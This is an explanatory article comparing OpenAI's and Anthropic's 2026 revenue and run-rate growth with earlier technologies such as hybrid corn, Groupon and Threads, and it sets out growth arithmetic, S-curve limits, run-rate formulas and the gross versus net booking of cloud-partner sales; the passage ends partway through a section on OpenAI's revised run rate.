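# AI company revenue and user growth compared with earlier technologies, and what fast adoption shows

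## Revenue, users and adoption: what is being compared

Generative AI companies sell access to models that generate text, computer code and images. The two largest specialists are OpenAI, which released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, compared with nine months for TikTok and four and a half years for Facebook, according to *Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an article for the research group Epoch AI. You and Bye judge that both companies are growing about as fast as, or faster than, any previous company of their size. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented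 growth* (2026) reported that a search across industries and eras found no company that had grown as quickly from Anthropic's level without acquisitions.

Technologies and companies that grew fast at first have had very different outcomes. The internet may have spread faster in the 1990s than any innovation before it, according to Akademika's description of the last edition of a standard textbook, and it became a permanent part of the economy. But telecom companies built too much capacity in the same years, and some went bankrupt. Groupon, which sells discount vouchers online, reached $1 billion in revenue faster than any earlier company, according to a business-school case by Beiles, Humphrey and colleagues. Its 2025 revenue was $498 million, according to Groupon's *Form 8-K* (2026), and its chief executive presented that as a return to growth after a decade.

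Threads, a social network that Meta linked to Instagram, is harder to classify. It gained 100 million accounts in five days in July 2023, as PhoneArena's *The number of daily Threads users is in free-fall* noted. Fortune (2023) cited estimates that its daily users had dropped from a peak of 44 million to fewer than 8 million by the end of that month. Threads later recovered, and Apptopia's *Threads Is Bleeding Users* put it at 400 million monthly users in January 2026, though daily use was falling again by then.

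### Four quantities

"Growth" here can refer to any of four quantities. A company's *sales* are the money customers pay it. A product's *users* are the people or accounts that its maker counts as active over some period. A technology's *adoption* is the share of people or businesses that use it at all, from any supplier. The *value* of its use is the benefit users get from it, whether or not they pay.

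In an invented town of 10,000 adults, one company offers a translation app. Two thousand adults use it, so adoption is 20%, and 100 of them pay $10 a month for extra features, which brings in $12,000 a year. If the company raises the price to $20 and nobody leaves, revenue doubles, but the number of users, the adoption rate and the usefulness of the translations don't change. If a rival then launches a free app and the same 2,000 people open accounts there too, the two companies together report 4,000 users, but adoption is still 20%. If those people switch from translating menus to translating contracts, the value they get may rise a great deal without any change in revenue, user counts or adoption.

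Groupon's figures show how these quantities can differ. When the company was preparing to sell shares in 2011, it had 142.9 million email subscribers, but only 20% had ever bought a voucher and only 10% had bought more than one, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Groupon IPO*. It initially reported $1.52 billion in revenue for the first half of that year, counting everything customers paid. After the US markets regulator questioned this, it reported only what it kept after paying merchants, which was $688 million. Some merchants were also losing money. A restaurant that offered $50 of food for $25 received $12.50, which was less than the cost of the food, so it had little reason to repeat the offer.

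ChatGPT's early growth shows a similar but smaller gap. Between January 2024 and April 2025, its total users rose about 4.5-fold while its paying users rose about 3.3-fold, according to figures in Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*.

### The arithmetic of growth

The simplest measure of growth is a multiple, which is the figure at the end of a period divided by the figure at the start. A multiple of 3 means growth of 200%. To compare periods of different lengths, analysts convert the multiple into a continuous growth rate, r, which is the natural logarithm of the multiple divided by the length of the period in years. The doubling time is then ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by r. A company that triples its sales in a year has r = ln 3 = 1.10 and a doubling time of 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months. A company whose sales grow 7% a year takes a little over ten years to double them.

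OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined rise from $30 billion to $105 billion in roughly seven and a half months is a multiple of 3.5, which gives an r of about 2 and a doubling time of about four months. At the same pace, the multiple over twelve months would be about 7.5, the figure on You and Bye's chart. That figure is a projection because the full twelve months had not yet passed, and You and Bye caution that growth may already have eased during 2026.

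Charts of such growth often use a logarithmic scale, on which equal vertical distances represent equal multiples, so the step from $1 billion to $10 billion is as tall as the step from $10 billion to $100 billion. On this scale, constant percentage growth appears as a straight line and a slowdown appears as a downward bend. On an ordinary scale, steady exponential growth always looks as if it has just taken off, no matter when the chart ends, so readers can easily miss a slowdown.

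Percentage growth normally falls as a company gets bigger. To double, a company with $100 billion in sales must find another $100 billion, often after the easiest customers have signed up. Mauboussin and Callahan measured five-year sales growth among listed American companies from 1950 to 2024. Companies that started with sales of $2–5 billion, in 2024 dollars, grew by an average of 7.0% a year, with a standard deviation of 10.6 points. Those that started with $8–12 billion grew by an average of 5.7%, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points. Because both the average and the spread are smaller, extreme growth is rarer among the larger companies. Mauboussin and Callahan add that such base rates can shift when the world changes, so they give a starting estimate for an AI company's growth rather than a limit on it.

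Size eventually limits how fast revenue can grow. You and Bye calculate that if the two companies' combined revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They don't offer this as a forecast. Either growth slows within that time or AI changes the whole economy.

### The S-curve and its missing ceiling

The standard model of growth that slows is the logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S:

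N(t) = K / (1 + e^(-r(t - t0)))

N is the number of users (or the amount of sales) at time t, K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate, and t0 is the date at which N reaches half the ceiling. The growth rate at any moment is r × (1 − N/K), so a product grows at 99% of its initial rate when it has reached 1% of its ceiling, and at 10% of that rate when it has reached 90%.

A logistic curve is almost exactly exponential when it is far below its ceiling. The table follows three invented products that differ only in their ceilings. Each starts with 1 million users, and at its initial growth rate that number would triple every year.

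| Year | Ceiling of 100 million | Ceiling of 1,000 million | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 8.9 | 9 |
| 3 | 21 | 26 | 27 |
| 4 | 45 | 75 | 81 |
| 5 | 71 | 196 | 243 |
| 6 | 88 | 422 | 729 |

The ceilings for the first two products differ tenfold, but after two years their user numbers differ by only 7%. A slightly loose definition of "user" would be enough to hide that difference.

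Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that noisy data is not the only problem. Early observations give a good estimate of the growth rate, r, but a very poor one of the ceiling, K. The logistic formula also assumes that resistance builds steadily from the beginning, which may not be true of real markets. The paper constructs S-curves that are perfectly exponential until they reach half their ceiling, so even perfect data from before that point could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. Early fits also tend to underestimate the ceiling, because a curve fitted before the turning point usually places that point near the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert expected world oil production to peak between 1985 and 2000, and forecasters have announced an imminent peak many times since. A study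 of July 2020 predicted about 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, less than a tenth of the number recorded by the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote. They advise treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that resistance sets in quickly.

Research on consumer products supports this. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* reports that estimates of how many people will eventually adopt a product are often close to the number who already have, and that they rise as new data arrive. Epoch AI fitted an S-curve when close to 40% of American businesses were paying for AI products, according to its adjusted figures from the payments company Ramp. The curve projected about 80% by 2028, though Epoch AI called the exercise naive. The forecast may turn out right, but this method tends to project roughly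 a doubling whether or not one will happen.

Adoption cannot exceed 100% of a population, but revenue has no such limit because existing customers can always buy more or pay more. A forecaster can therefore say something about how much further adoption can grow while knowing very little about the ceiling on revenue.

Long exponential growth doesn't prove that there is no ceiling. Suppose a company launches a new kind of product every two years, and each product's sales follow an S-curve of the same steep shape but with ten times the ceiling of the one before. Total sales then grow about tenfold every two years for as long as the launches continue. On a log chart they form a nearly straight line with ripples, even though each product's sales eventually level off. If one launch fails, growth fades as the latest successful product fills its market.

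You and Bye raise this possibility for AI. ChatGPT and the model GPT-4 lifted OpenAI's revenue from at most tens of millions of dollars a year to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. You and Bye suggest that coding agents, programs that write and test software with limited supervision, may have started another such surge in late 2025. They can't settle how many more surges lie ahead, or whether each improvement in the models starts a new growth curve or the AI market as a whole saturates.

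### What drives the curve

Much of the research on diffusion, the spread of a technology through a population, began with a study of hybrid maize. The seed reached Iowa farmers in 1928 and yielded about 20% more per acre than older varieties, but farmers had to buy it again every year. The sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross interviewed 259 farmers in two Iowa communities. Rogers (1983), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, reports that 10% had adopted the seed by 1933, 40% by 1936 and all but two farmers by 1941. The average farmer adopted it about nine years after first hearing of it. Farmers usually heard about the seed from salesmen, but it was mostly neighbours who persuaded them to adopt it.

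In *Hybrid Corn*, the economist Zvi Griliches (1957) explained the adoption curve by profit. He fitted a separate logistic curve to each state and crop-reporting district, and compared their starting dates, slopes and ceilings. Adoption started earlier where seed producers could expect to earn more by entering the market. Where farmers gained more by switching, adoption rose faster and reached a higher ceiling, meaning that more farmers eventually used the seed.

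The sociologist Everett Rogers saw diffusion as mainly a social process. People differ in how readily they try new things, from "innovators" to "laggards", and most judge an innovation by the experience of others like themselves. He argued that people adopt an innovation faster when they see it as better than what came before, suited to their existing habits and needs, simple, easy to try, and visible in its results. He thought it "ridiculous" to treat profit as the only cause, and the two camps argued for years. *Hybrid Corn Revisited* (Dixon, 1980) reassessed the corn data, and Rogers interpreted the outcome as showing that profitability and fit with farmers' habits work together.

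The marketing scholar Frank Bass modeled social influence with an equation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on eleven products. In his model, the chance that someone who has not yet bought will buy now is p + q × (the share of eventual buyers who already have). Here p represents outside influence, such as advertising, and q represents imitation. The textbook chapter *Product Adoption and Diffusion* gives average values between 0.0007 and 0.03 for p and between 0.38 and 0.53 for q. With p at 0.01 and q at 0.4, the yearly rate of buying among those who remain is about 1% at launch and 21% once half the market has bought. If p is zero, the model reduces to the logistic curve. If q is zero, the adoption curve is not S-shaped, and adoption is fastest on the first day. The launch of Threads, which had Instagram's audience, looks more like that case than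 like the spread of hybrid corn.

Bass's model covers only first purchases, so it leaves out people who later stop using a product. Rogers does discuss stopping, which he calls "discontinuance", and concludes from the studies available to him that innovations which spread quickly have low rates of it. This supports treating fast adoption as a sign of worth. But Rogers also warns that diffusion researchers have mostly studied innovations that succeeded, and he cites a US government estimate that 90% of new products fail within four years.

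### Durable value

Durable value here means that customers keep paying more than the service costs to supply, because it is worth more to them than they pay. In the invented town, suppose a $20 monthly subscription costs the company $15 to supply and is worth $30 to the subscriber. The company gains $5 and the subscriber gains $10, so both have a reason to continue. Economists call the subscriber's gain consumer surplus, which is the most a user would pay minus what the user does pay.

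If the $20 subscription instead costs $25 a month to supply, subscribers are just as pleased and sales can grow just as fast, but the company loses $5 a month on each subscriber and its investors cover the loss. Or the subscription might be worth only $12 to people who signed up out of curiosity and haven't yet cancelled. For some months, sales look the same in all three cases.

Over a month, the cost of supply is mainly the computing needed to answer requests. Over several years, it also includes data centres and the training of new models, if customers would leave a company that stopped improving. Mauboussin and Callahan make a similar point for investors, that growth creates value for a company only when the return on its investment exceeds the cost of capital.

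The definition leaves out the 1,900 people in the town who use the app for free. Together they may well benefit more than the 100 who pay, but their benefit lasts only as long as someone else, such as an advertiser or an investor, covers the cost of serving them.

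## Annualised revenue and the revenue actually earned

When OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined run rate reached $105 billion in August 2026, the two companies together had never earned that much in a year. Recognised revenue is what a company books for a past period under accounting rules (in the United States, GAAP). If a company's sales barely change over a year, its run rate and recognised revenue for that year are nearly equal. If its sales grow tenfold in a year, its run rate is about two and a half times its recognised revenue for the past twelve months.

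### The record since 2023

Until late 2026, outsiders knew Anthropic's sales mostly from run rates that the company announced when it raised money or signed a partnership. On October 26, 2026, its accounts became public in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with the SEC, the US markets regulator, before first selling shares to the public. Amendments in November added third-quarter figures and an official run rate, and the company went public later that month. OpenAI is still private, so outsiders have fewer figures for it, and those come from investors and leaks.

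The table gives both companies' figures in billions of dollars. Recognised revenue is the total for the period in the left-hand column, and each run rate is for the date beside it.

| Period | Anthropic, recognised revenue | Anthropic, run rate | OpenAI, recognised revenue | OpenAI, run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.041 | – | – | 1 |
| 2024 | 0.386 | – | – | – |
| 2025 | 4.6 | 9 (year end) | 13.1 | about 21 (year end, implied) |
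| Q1 2026 | 4.7 | 14 (February) | – | – |
| Q2 2026 | 11.6 | 30 (early April), 47 (May) | about 6.7 (implied) | – |
| Q3 2026 | 17.0 | 65 (August), 71 (end of September) | 10 | about 40 (August, implied), 50 (end of September) |
| Q4 2026 so far | – | 81 (end of October) | – | 50 (end of November) |

Anthropic's annual figures come from *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), which presents ChatGPT's compilation of figures from the filing. The same compilation puts revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.286 billion, which agrees with the $16.3 billion reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) gives $11.555 billion for the second quarter and $16.956 billion for the third. Subtracting the second-quarter figure from the half-year total leaves $4.7 billion for the first quarter.

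Most of the earlier run rates come from Anthropic's own statements. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, collected three from its announcements: about $9 billion at the end of 2025, more than $30 billion in April 2026 and more than $47 billion in May. The February 2026 figure is from Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, and the August figure is from Newsquawk's *Anthropic revenue run rate surpasses USD 65bln ahead of IPO*.

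Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $197 million at the end of 2024, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an investment newsletter's reading of the filing. Seven quarters later it was 86 times as large. Revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The dollar increase also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Cape Fear Advisors found no earlier quarter on record in which revenue rose by less than it had the quarter before.

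Price cuts account for part of this. Anthropic put the effect of cheaper new models and contractual discounts at about $600 million between the two quarters. Adding that back brings the third quarter's increase to $6.0 billion, still below the second quarter's.

According to Cape Fear Advisors, the journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. The third-quarter figure is from The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, which reported growth of nearly 50%, implying second-quarter revenue of about $6.7 billion. The 2023 run rate is from You and Bye. The two implied run rates are You and Bye's combined totals minus Anthropic's share, so rounding in either figure makes them less precise.

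OpenAI's run rate of $50 billion at the end of September replaced a figure of $70 billion that news outlets had published weeks earlier. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) traces the difference to sales through partners, which Anthropic counts in full and OpenAI counts only in part. The two companies' columns are therefore not strictly comparable, but each company's run rate can still be compared with its own recognised revenue.

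### How Anthropic calculates its run rate

For years, "run rate" had no published definition at Anthropic. When the company announced its $47 billion in May 2026, Willison supposed that such figures usually came from multiplying the latest month by 12. Two days later Willison quoted a more exact formula, which a person familiar with the matter had given to Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews. The formula in the filing is the same:

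Run rate = 13 × (usage fees of the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription fees)

Anthropic charges usage fees for the text and code its models process, measured in tokens, which are chunks of text a few characters long. At a given price per token, the fee rises in proportion to the number of tokens a customer uses. Subscription fees are fixed monthly payments.

Every 28-day window contains exactly four of each weekday, which avoids the apparent drop in office work when a calendar month has five weekends. Thirteen windows make 364 days, one day short of a year.

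Suppose a company bills $500 million for usage over 28 days and $100 million a month for subscriptions. Its run rate is 13 × $500 million plus 12 × $100 million, or $7.7 billion. Now suppose that $10 million of the usage revenue came from one customer's single job, such as translating an archive. That job adds $130 million to the run rate, although the archive needs translating only once.

*Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage. If the run rate of $81 billion at the end of October had the same split, it was calculated from about $5 billion of usage fees over four weeks and about $1.35 billion of monthly subscriptions, or roughly $6.3 billion of actual sales.

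According to Ehsan's summary, Anthropic warns that the run rate is no substitute for GAAP revenue and is not a forecast, and that nobody outside the company has verified it. Holidays can affect it because people work less and use fewer tokens. It can also include money from customers Anthropic later finds to be breaking its usage policies. The company expects growth in the run rate to slow, perhaps sharply. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reported that the company noted revenue growth of 1,206% for the first nine months of 2026 but told investors that it "cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all".

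Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic expected trouble. The points about method are more informative because they describe how the figure can move without any lasting change in demand. The SEC's involvement doesn't remove these problems, since the cover states that no regulator has judged the filing's accuracy.

### Three sizes for one company

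In November 2026, a writer could truthfully have given any of three figures for Anthropic's annualised or annual sales.

| Figure | Sales behind it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $81 billion | About four weeks to October 31, 2026 | The pace of sales in October |
| $68 billion | July to September 2026, times four | The average pace over the summer |
| $35 billion | October 2025 to September 2026 | Money earned over a full year |

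The $35 billion is Anthropic's revenue for the last quarter of 2025 plus the first nine months of 2026. Revenue for those nine months was $33.2 billion, which was 13.06 times the revenue for the same months of 2025, so the 2025 figure must have been $2.5 billion. Subtracting that from the $4.6 billion for all of 2025 leaves $2.0 billion for the last quarter, and adding this to the $33.2 billion gives $35.3 billion.

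All three figures are based on actual sales, and they differ mainly because those sales come from different periods. An average over a period roughly matches the pace at its midpoint. The third quarter's midpoint is mid-August, about two months before the midpoint of the October window. The trailing year's midpoint is April 1, 2026, and Anthropic announced on April 6 that its run rate had passed $30 billion. So the trailing figure is close to the run rate half a year earlier.

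A supplier judging how much computing Anthropic needs this winter would want the $81 billion figure. An investor who wants a recent pace but distrusts a four-week window would prefer the $68 billion, because it rests on three months of booked revenue. Ranking Anthropic against other companies by annual sales requires the $35 billion, because the other companies earned their figures over a full year. The accounts for 2025, the last full year, show a fourth figure of $4.6 billion.

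### Deriving the gap

The distance between a run rate and a year's revenue follows from the growth rate. Let R be the current pace of sales per year, and let g be the continuous growth rate (ln of the yearly multiple). If growth is steady, the pace of sales t years from now is R × e^(gt), with negative values of t for the past. Adding up the pace over the past year (the integral from t = −1 to t = 0) gives

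past year's revenue = R × (1 − e^(−g)) / g

and adding it up over the coming year (from t = 0 to t = 1) gives

next year's revenue = R × (e^g − 1) / g

If sales triple every year, g is ln 3, or 1.10. The past year's revenue is then (1 − 1/3)/1.10 = 0.61 times the current run rate, and the coming year's is (3 − 1)/1.10 = 1.82 times the current run rate. A company with a run rate of $10 billion would have earned $6.1 billion over the past year and would earn $18.2 billion over the next.

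| Yearly multiple | Past year's revenue as a share of the run rate | Next year's revenue as a share of the run rate, if growth holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no growth) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 1.82 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 2.49 |
| 12 | 0.37 | 4.43 |

While a company grows, its run rate is always higher than its revenue for the past year, but it is not necessarily an exaggeration. The run rate equals the next year's revenue if sales stay at their current level, underestimates it if they keep rising, and overestimates it if they fall.

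OpenAI's 2025 figures fit the formula well. The company earned $13.1 billion that year and ended it with an implied run rate of about $21 billion. The ratio of revenue to run rate is 0.62, close to the formula's value for sales that triple.

Anthropic's figures do not fit the steady-growth formula well. At the end of September 2026, its trailing revenue was $35 billion and its run rate was $71 billion. That is a ratio of 0.50, which the formula gives for a company growing fivefold a year. But Anthropic's third-quarter sales were twelve times those of a year earlier, and steady growth at that rate would have produced a ratio of 0.37 and trailing revenue of $26 billion. The actual ratio was higher because sales rose sharply in the spring of 2026 and more slowly in late summer, so Anthropic spent more of the year near its latest sales level than the formula assumes. When trailing revenue is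 a larger share of the run rate than the yearly multiple implies, growth has usually slowed during the year.

Forecasting revenue is much harder, because the monthly growth rate, g, is then a guess. Anthropic's recognised revenue and run rates together give a rough estimate of its past growth. Its pace of sales rose about 14% a month between the second-quarter average and the third-quarter average. It then rose about 5% between the third-quarter average ($68 billion) and the September run rate ($71 billion), whose midpoints are about a month apart, and 14% in October. Using the formula, a run rate of $81 billion would produce about $110 billion of revenue over the following year at 5% monthly growth, and nearly $200 billion at 14%.

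The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors projected Anthropic's revenue for next year at $193 billion or more using any of the growth rates it measured from the S-1, but at about $82 billion if the third quarter's slowdown continued. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic published its October run rate of $81 billion. Sales would then have had to stop growing almost at once for the low projection to hold, so it looks too pessimistic, though one good month can't rule it out.

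### Usage fees and subscription contracts

Software companies have long reported annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of their current subscription contracts. Journalists often use "ARR" for annualised revenue of any kind, as Mills does for OpenAI. This is misleading when most of the revenue comes from usage rather than subscriptions.

If a law firm signs a one-year contract for 100 staff at $30 a month each, the supplier can count on $36,000 over the year, however rarely the lawyers open the program. A second firm without such a contract might spend $3,000 on tokens in four weeks while its programmers rewrite an old billing system. Under Anthropic's formula, that spending adds $39,000 to the run rate, slightly more than the law firm's contract. But the second firm owes nothing more once the rewrite is finished, and it may use a rival supplier for its next project.

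Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, said in an interview for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* that Anthropic's revenue "looks repeatable but not necessarily contractual". He also expected Anthropic to drop subscriptions eventually, which would make its sales depend entirely on usage.

Usage revenue depends on price as well as volume. If customers process 10% more tokens and the price per token falls 20%, revenue drops 12%. Kedrosky sees falling token prices as a direct risk to the 80% of Anthropic's revenue that comes from usage. A fixed-price subscription contract would delay the effect until renewal. Customers also move quickly to new models, so Anthropic has to keep releasing them to maintain its sales. According to Cape Fear Advisors, over 80% of the company's third-quarter revenue came from models released in the six months to September 30.

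Usage revenue can still be a useful guide. Electricity companies also bill by usage, and their sales are fairly dependable because households keep using electricity. A business that has built an AI model into its customer service may use it just as steadily. Usage can also grow without a new contract, so a supplier earns more as soon as customers find more uses for a model. How steady AI revenue is depends on how many customers stay and how much they keep spending, and multiplying four weeks of fees by 13 doesn't measure either.

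The subscription half of the formula has a milder version of the same weakness, because multiplying a month's fees by 12 is accurate only if new subscribers replace those who cancel. Augment notes that "run rate" can also be based on recent bookings, which are orders that customers have signed, rather than recent sales.

### Cyber Monday and OpenAI's flat autumn

The shorter the window, the more a single event can distort a run rate. In early December 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that ChatGPT's advertising business had reached a run rate of $3 billion after a spike on Cyber Monday (November 30), one of the busiest online shopping days of the year. The run rate had been $2 billion before the holiday period, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

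Friar spoke within days of the spike, so the figure seems to be Cyber Monday's sales multiplied by 365, as if every day sold as much. If so, ChatGPT sold about $8.2 million of advertising that day, compared with about $5.5 million on an ordinary day in November. The extra $2.7 million added $1 billion to the run rate. Even if sales had stayed at the Cyber Monday level for four days, OpenAI would have earned only about $11 million more than usual.

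The underlying business had still grown. OpenAI had announced an advertising run rate of $1 billion around the end of August (Battelle, 2026, *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*), so even at the pre-holiday $2 billion, the rate had doubled in about three months. The $2 billion is a better measure of the business than the $3 billion, though both are small beside OpenAI's total run rate.

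OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected internally, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The shortfall implies that OpenAI had projected about $62 billion, which would have required 25% growth in two months. That is somewhat slower than the third-quarter pace, so the projection assumed that the summer's growth would largely continue.

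The *Journal*'s sources partly blamed the flat revenue on a poor reception for OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that insiders also said customers had not raised their spending. OpenAI replied that its advertising was growing rapidly and that its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. Both statements can be true even if total revenue is flat, because the doubling came before the flat months and advertising is too small to change the total much.

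OpenAI's method for calculating its $50 billion figure is less clear than Anthropic's. Landymore describes a sum of active subscriptions and a yearly projection of recent usage, but OpenAI declined to explain the calculation to Forlini. OpenAI's recognised revenue for the quarter was $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter. If growth was steady, it ended the quarter at a pace of about $49 billion a year, so the $50 billion figure for the end of September is plausible.

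A leak revealed the flat autumn, whereas most of the rising figures in Anthropic's record came from its own press releases. Companies choose when to announce a run rate, and Newsquawk describes such disclosures as a standard way to set expectations of a company's value before it sells shares. A list of announced run rates will therefore contain many record months and few disappointing ones. Quarterly accounts are less selective because listed companies must publish them even after bad quarters.

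Recognised revenue, however, is slower to reflect a change in the pace of sales. If OpenAI's sales stay at a pace of $50 billion a year through December, it will book $12.5 billion for the fourth quarter, 25% more than for the third, even though the pace will not have risen during the quarter.

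## Sales through cloud partners and dollars counted twice

Many businesses buy Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The customer pays the provider, which shares the money with the developer. The developer may count the customer's whole payment as revenue (gross booking) or only its own share (net booking), and the choice affects both its run rate and its recognised revenue.

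### One sale under two methods

Under US accounting rules, a company that controls a service before the customer gets it is a principal, and books the full price as revenue. If the company instead arranges for someone else to supply the service, it is an agent, and books only its fee or share. A shop that buys shoes and resells them is a principal. A booking website that earns a commission on hotel rooms is usually an agent, because the hotel controls the rooms.

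Sales of AI models are harder to classify than sales of hotel rooms. The developer builds the model, but the cloud provider may run it on its own machines, bill the customer and handle the relationship. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, the accounting professor Francine McKenna said the test depends on who controls the client relationship and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. She added that two companies with the same business model can reach different answers, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the SEC.

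Suppose a customer pays $100 to use a model through a cloud platform. The cloud provider keeps $20 for making the sale and passes $80 to the model's developer, which spends $50 on computing to answer the customer's requests.

| | Gross booking | Net booking |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Computing | $50 | $50 |
| Cloud provider's share, as a sales cost | $20 | – |
| Operating profit | $30 | $30 |
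| Operating margin | 30% | 37.5% |
| Margin before sales costs | 50% | 37.5% |

The profit is $30 either way, because the developer receives and spends the same cash. Gross booking lowers the reported operating margin but raises the reported gross margin, which is the margin before sales costs.

Gross booking can also hide a fall in profit. If a customer who paid the developer $100 directly starts buying through the cloud at the same price, the developer's gross revenue stays at $100 while its profit falls by $20. Under net booking, its revenue also falls by $20.

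### What each company counts

Anthropic counts as revenue the full amount that customers pay for its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and records the cloud companies' shares as sales and marketing costs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, a summary of reporting by The Information in March 2026. Anthropic regards itself as the primary provider of the service and, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, sees the clouds as distribution channels.

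When Microsoft sold OpenAI's models through its cloud, Azure, OpenAI treated Microsoft as the primary provider and booked only its own 20% share as revenue. A $100 sale on Azure therefore added $20 to OpenAI's revenue, whereas a $100 sale of Claude on Amazon's cloud added $100 to Anthropic's. Both methods comply with GAAP.

OpenAI also made separate payments to Microsoft, equal to 20% of its own revenue, and it reported that revenue before deducting them. When a ChatGPT subscriber paid OpenAI $100, OpenAI booked $100 and then owed Microsoft $20. This is consistent with the test, since OpenAI itself supplies ChatGPT to the subscriber, but OpenAI's revenue therefore also included money it passed on to Microsoft.

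OpenAI stopped receiving its share of Azure sales around April 2026, when it revised its agreement with Microsoft, according to Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*.

### The April 2026 dispute

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced a run rate of more than $30 billion. That month Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told staff in a memo that Anthropic's accounting for its arrangements with Amazon and Google inflated the figure by about $8 billion, which would put the actual run rate at about $22 billion. The Verge obtained the memo, and Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* described the accusation.

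A Semafor article of April 10, *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it* (Albergotti, 2026), gave the same number a different meaning. It reported that OpenAI would *add* up to $8 billion to its own run rate if it switched to gross booking. At 20 cents of revenue per dollar sold, this implies that customers were spending up to $10 billion a year on OpenAI's models through partners, of which OpenAI counted $2 billion.

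In September, a source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net booking would lower the company's revenue by about 6–10%. Applied to the April run rate, that is $1.8–3 billion. Dresser's figure of $8 billion is 27% of the same run rate.

The size of the reduction depends on how much Anthropic sells through cloud partners and how much of each sale the partners keep. If half of its sales went through them (an invented figure), a reduction of 6–10% would mean the partners kept 12–20% of each sale. Dresser's figure would mean they kept 53%, which is a lot for a distributor, so the lower estimate is more plausible. Dresser also worked for a rival, though Axios' anonymous source may have wanted to defend Anthropic. Anthropic's mix of sales may also have changed between April and September.

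Whether OpenAI or Anthropic was ahead in the spring could depend on the method used. The table is in billions of dollars and uses the run rate of about $25 billion that The Decoder gave for OpenAI in March and Anthropic's $30 billion from April.

| Basis | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| As each company reported | 25 | 30 |
| Both gross | up to 33 | 30 |
| Both net, using the 6–10% estimate | 25 | 27–28 |
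| Both net, using Dresser's $8 billion | 25 | 22 |

Albergotti concluded that Anthropic had not quite overtaken OpenAI, which fits the gross comparison. By September, the reported figures were about $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Axios calculated that taking 6–10% off Anthropic's figure would still have left it $19–21 billion ahead.

Anthropic's IPO filing in October settled how much revenue the company had booked under GAAP. It also gave the operating profit, which is the same whether revenue is booked gross or net. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). If net booking reduced that revenue by 6–10%, revenue would be $10.4–10.9 billion and the operating margin would be 9.0–9.4% instead of 8.4%.

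The filing was not enough to settle the comparison with OpenAI, which has not published its own accounts. Axios expected Anthropic to explain in its letters to the SEC why it books these sales gross. The SEC normally releases such letters no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect.

### OpenAI's $70 billion and $50 billion

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on September 29 that OpenAI's run rate had grown more than 70% since the start of the third quarter, to almost $70 billion. On October 8, the *Financial Times* reported that the run rate at the end of September was close to $50 billion.

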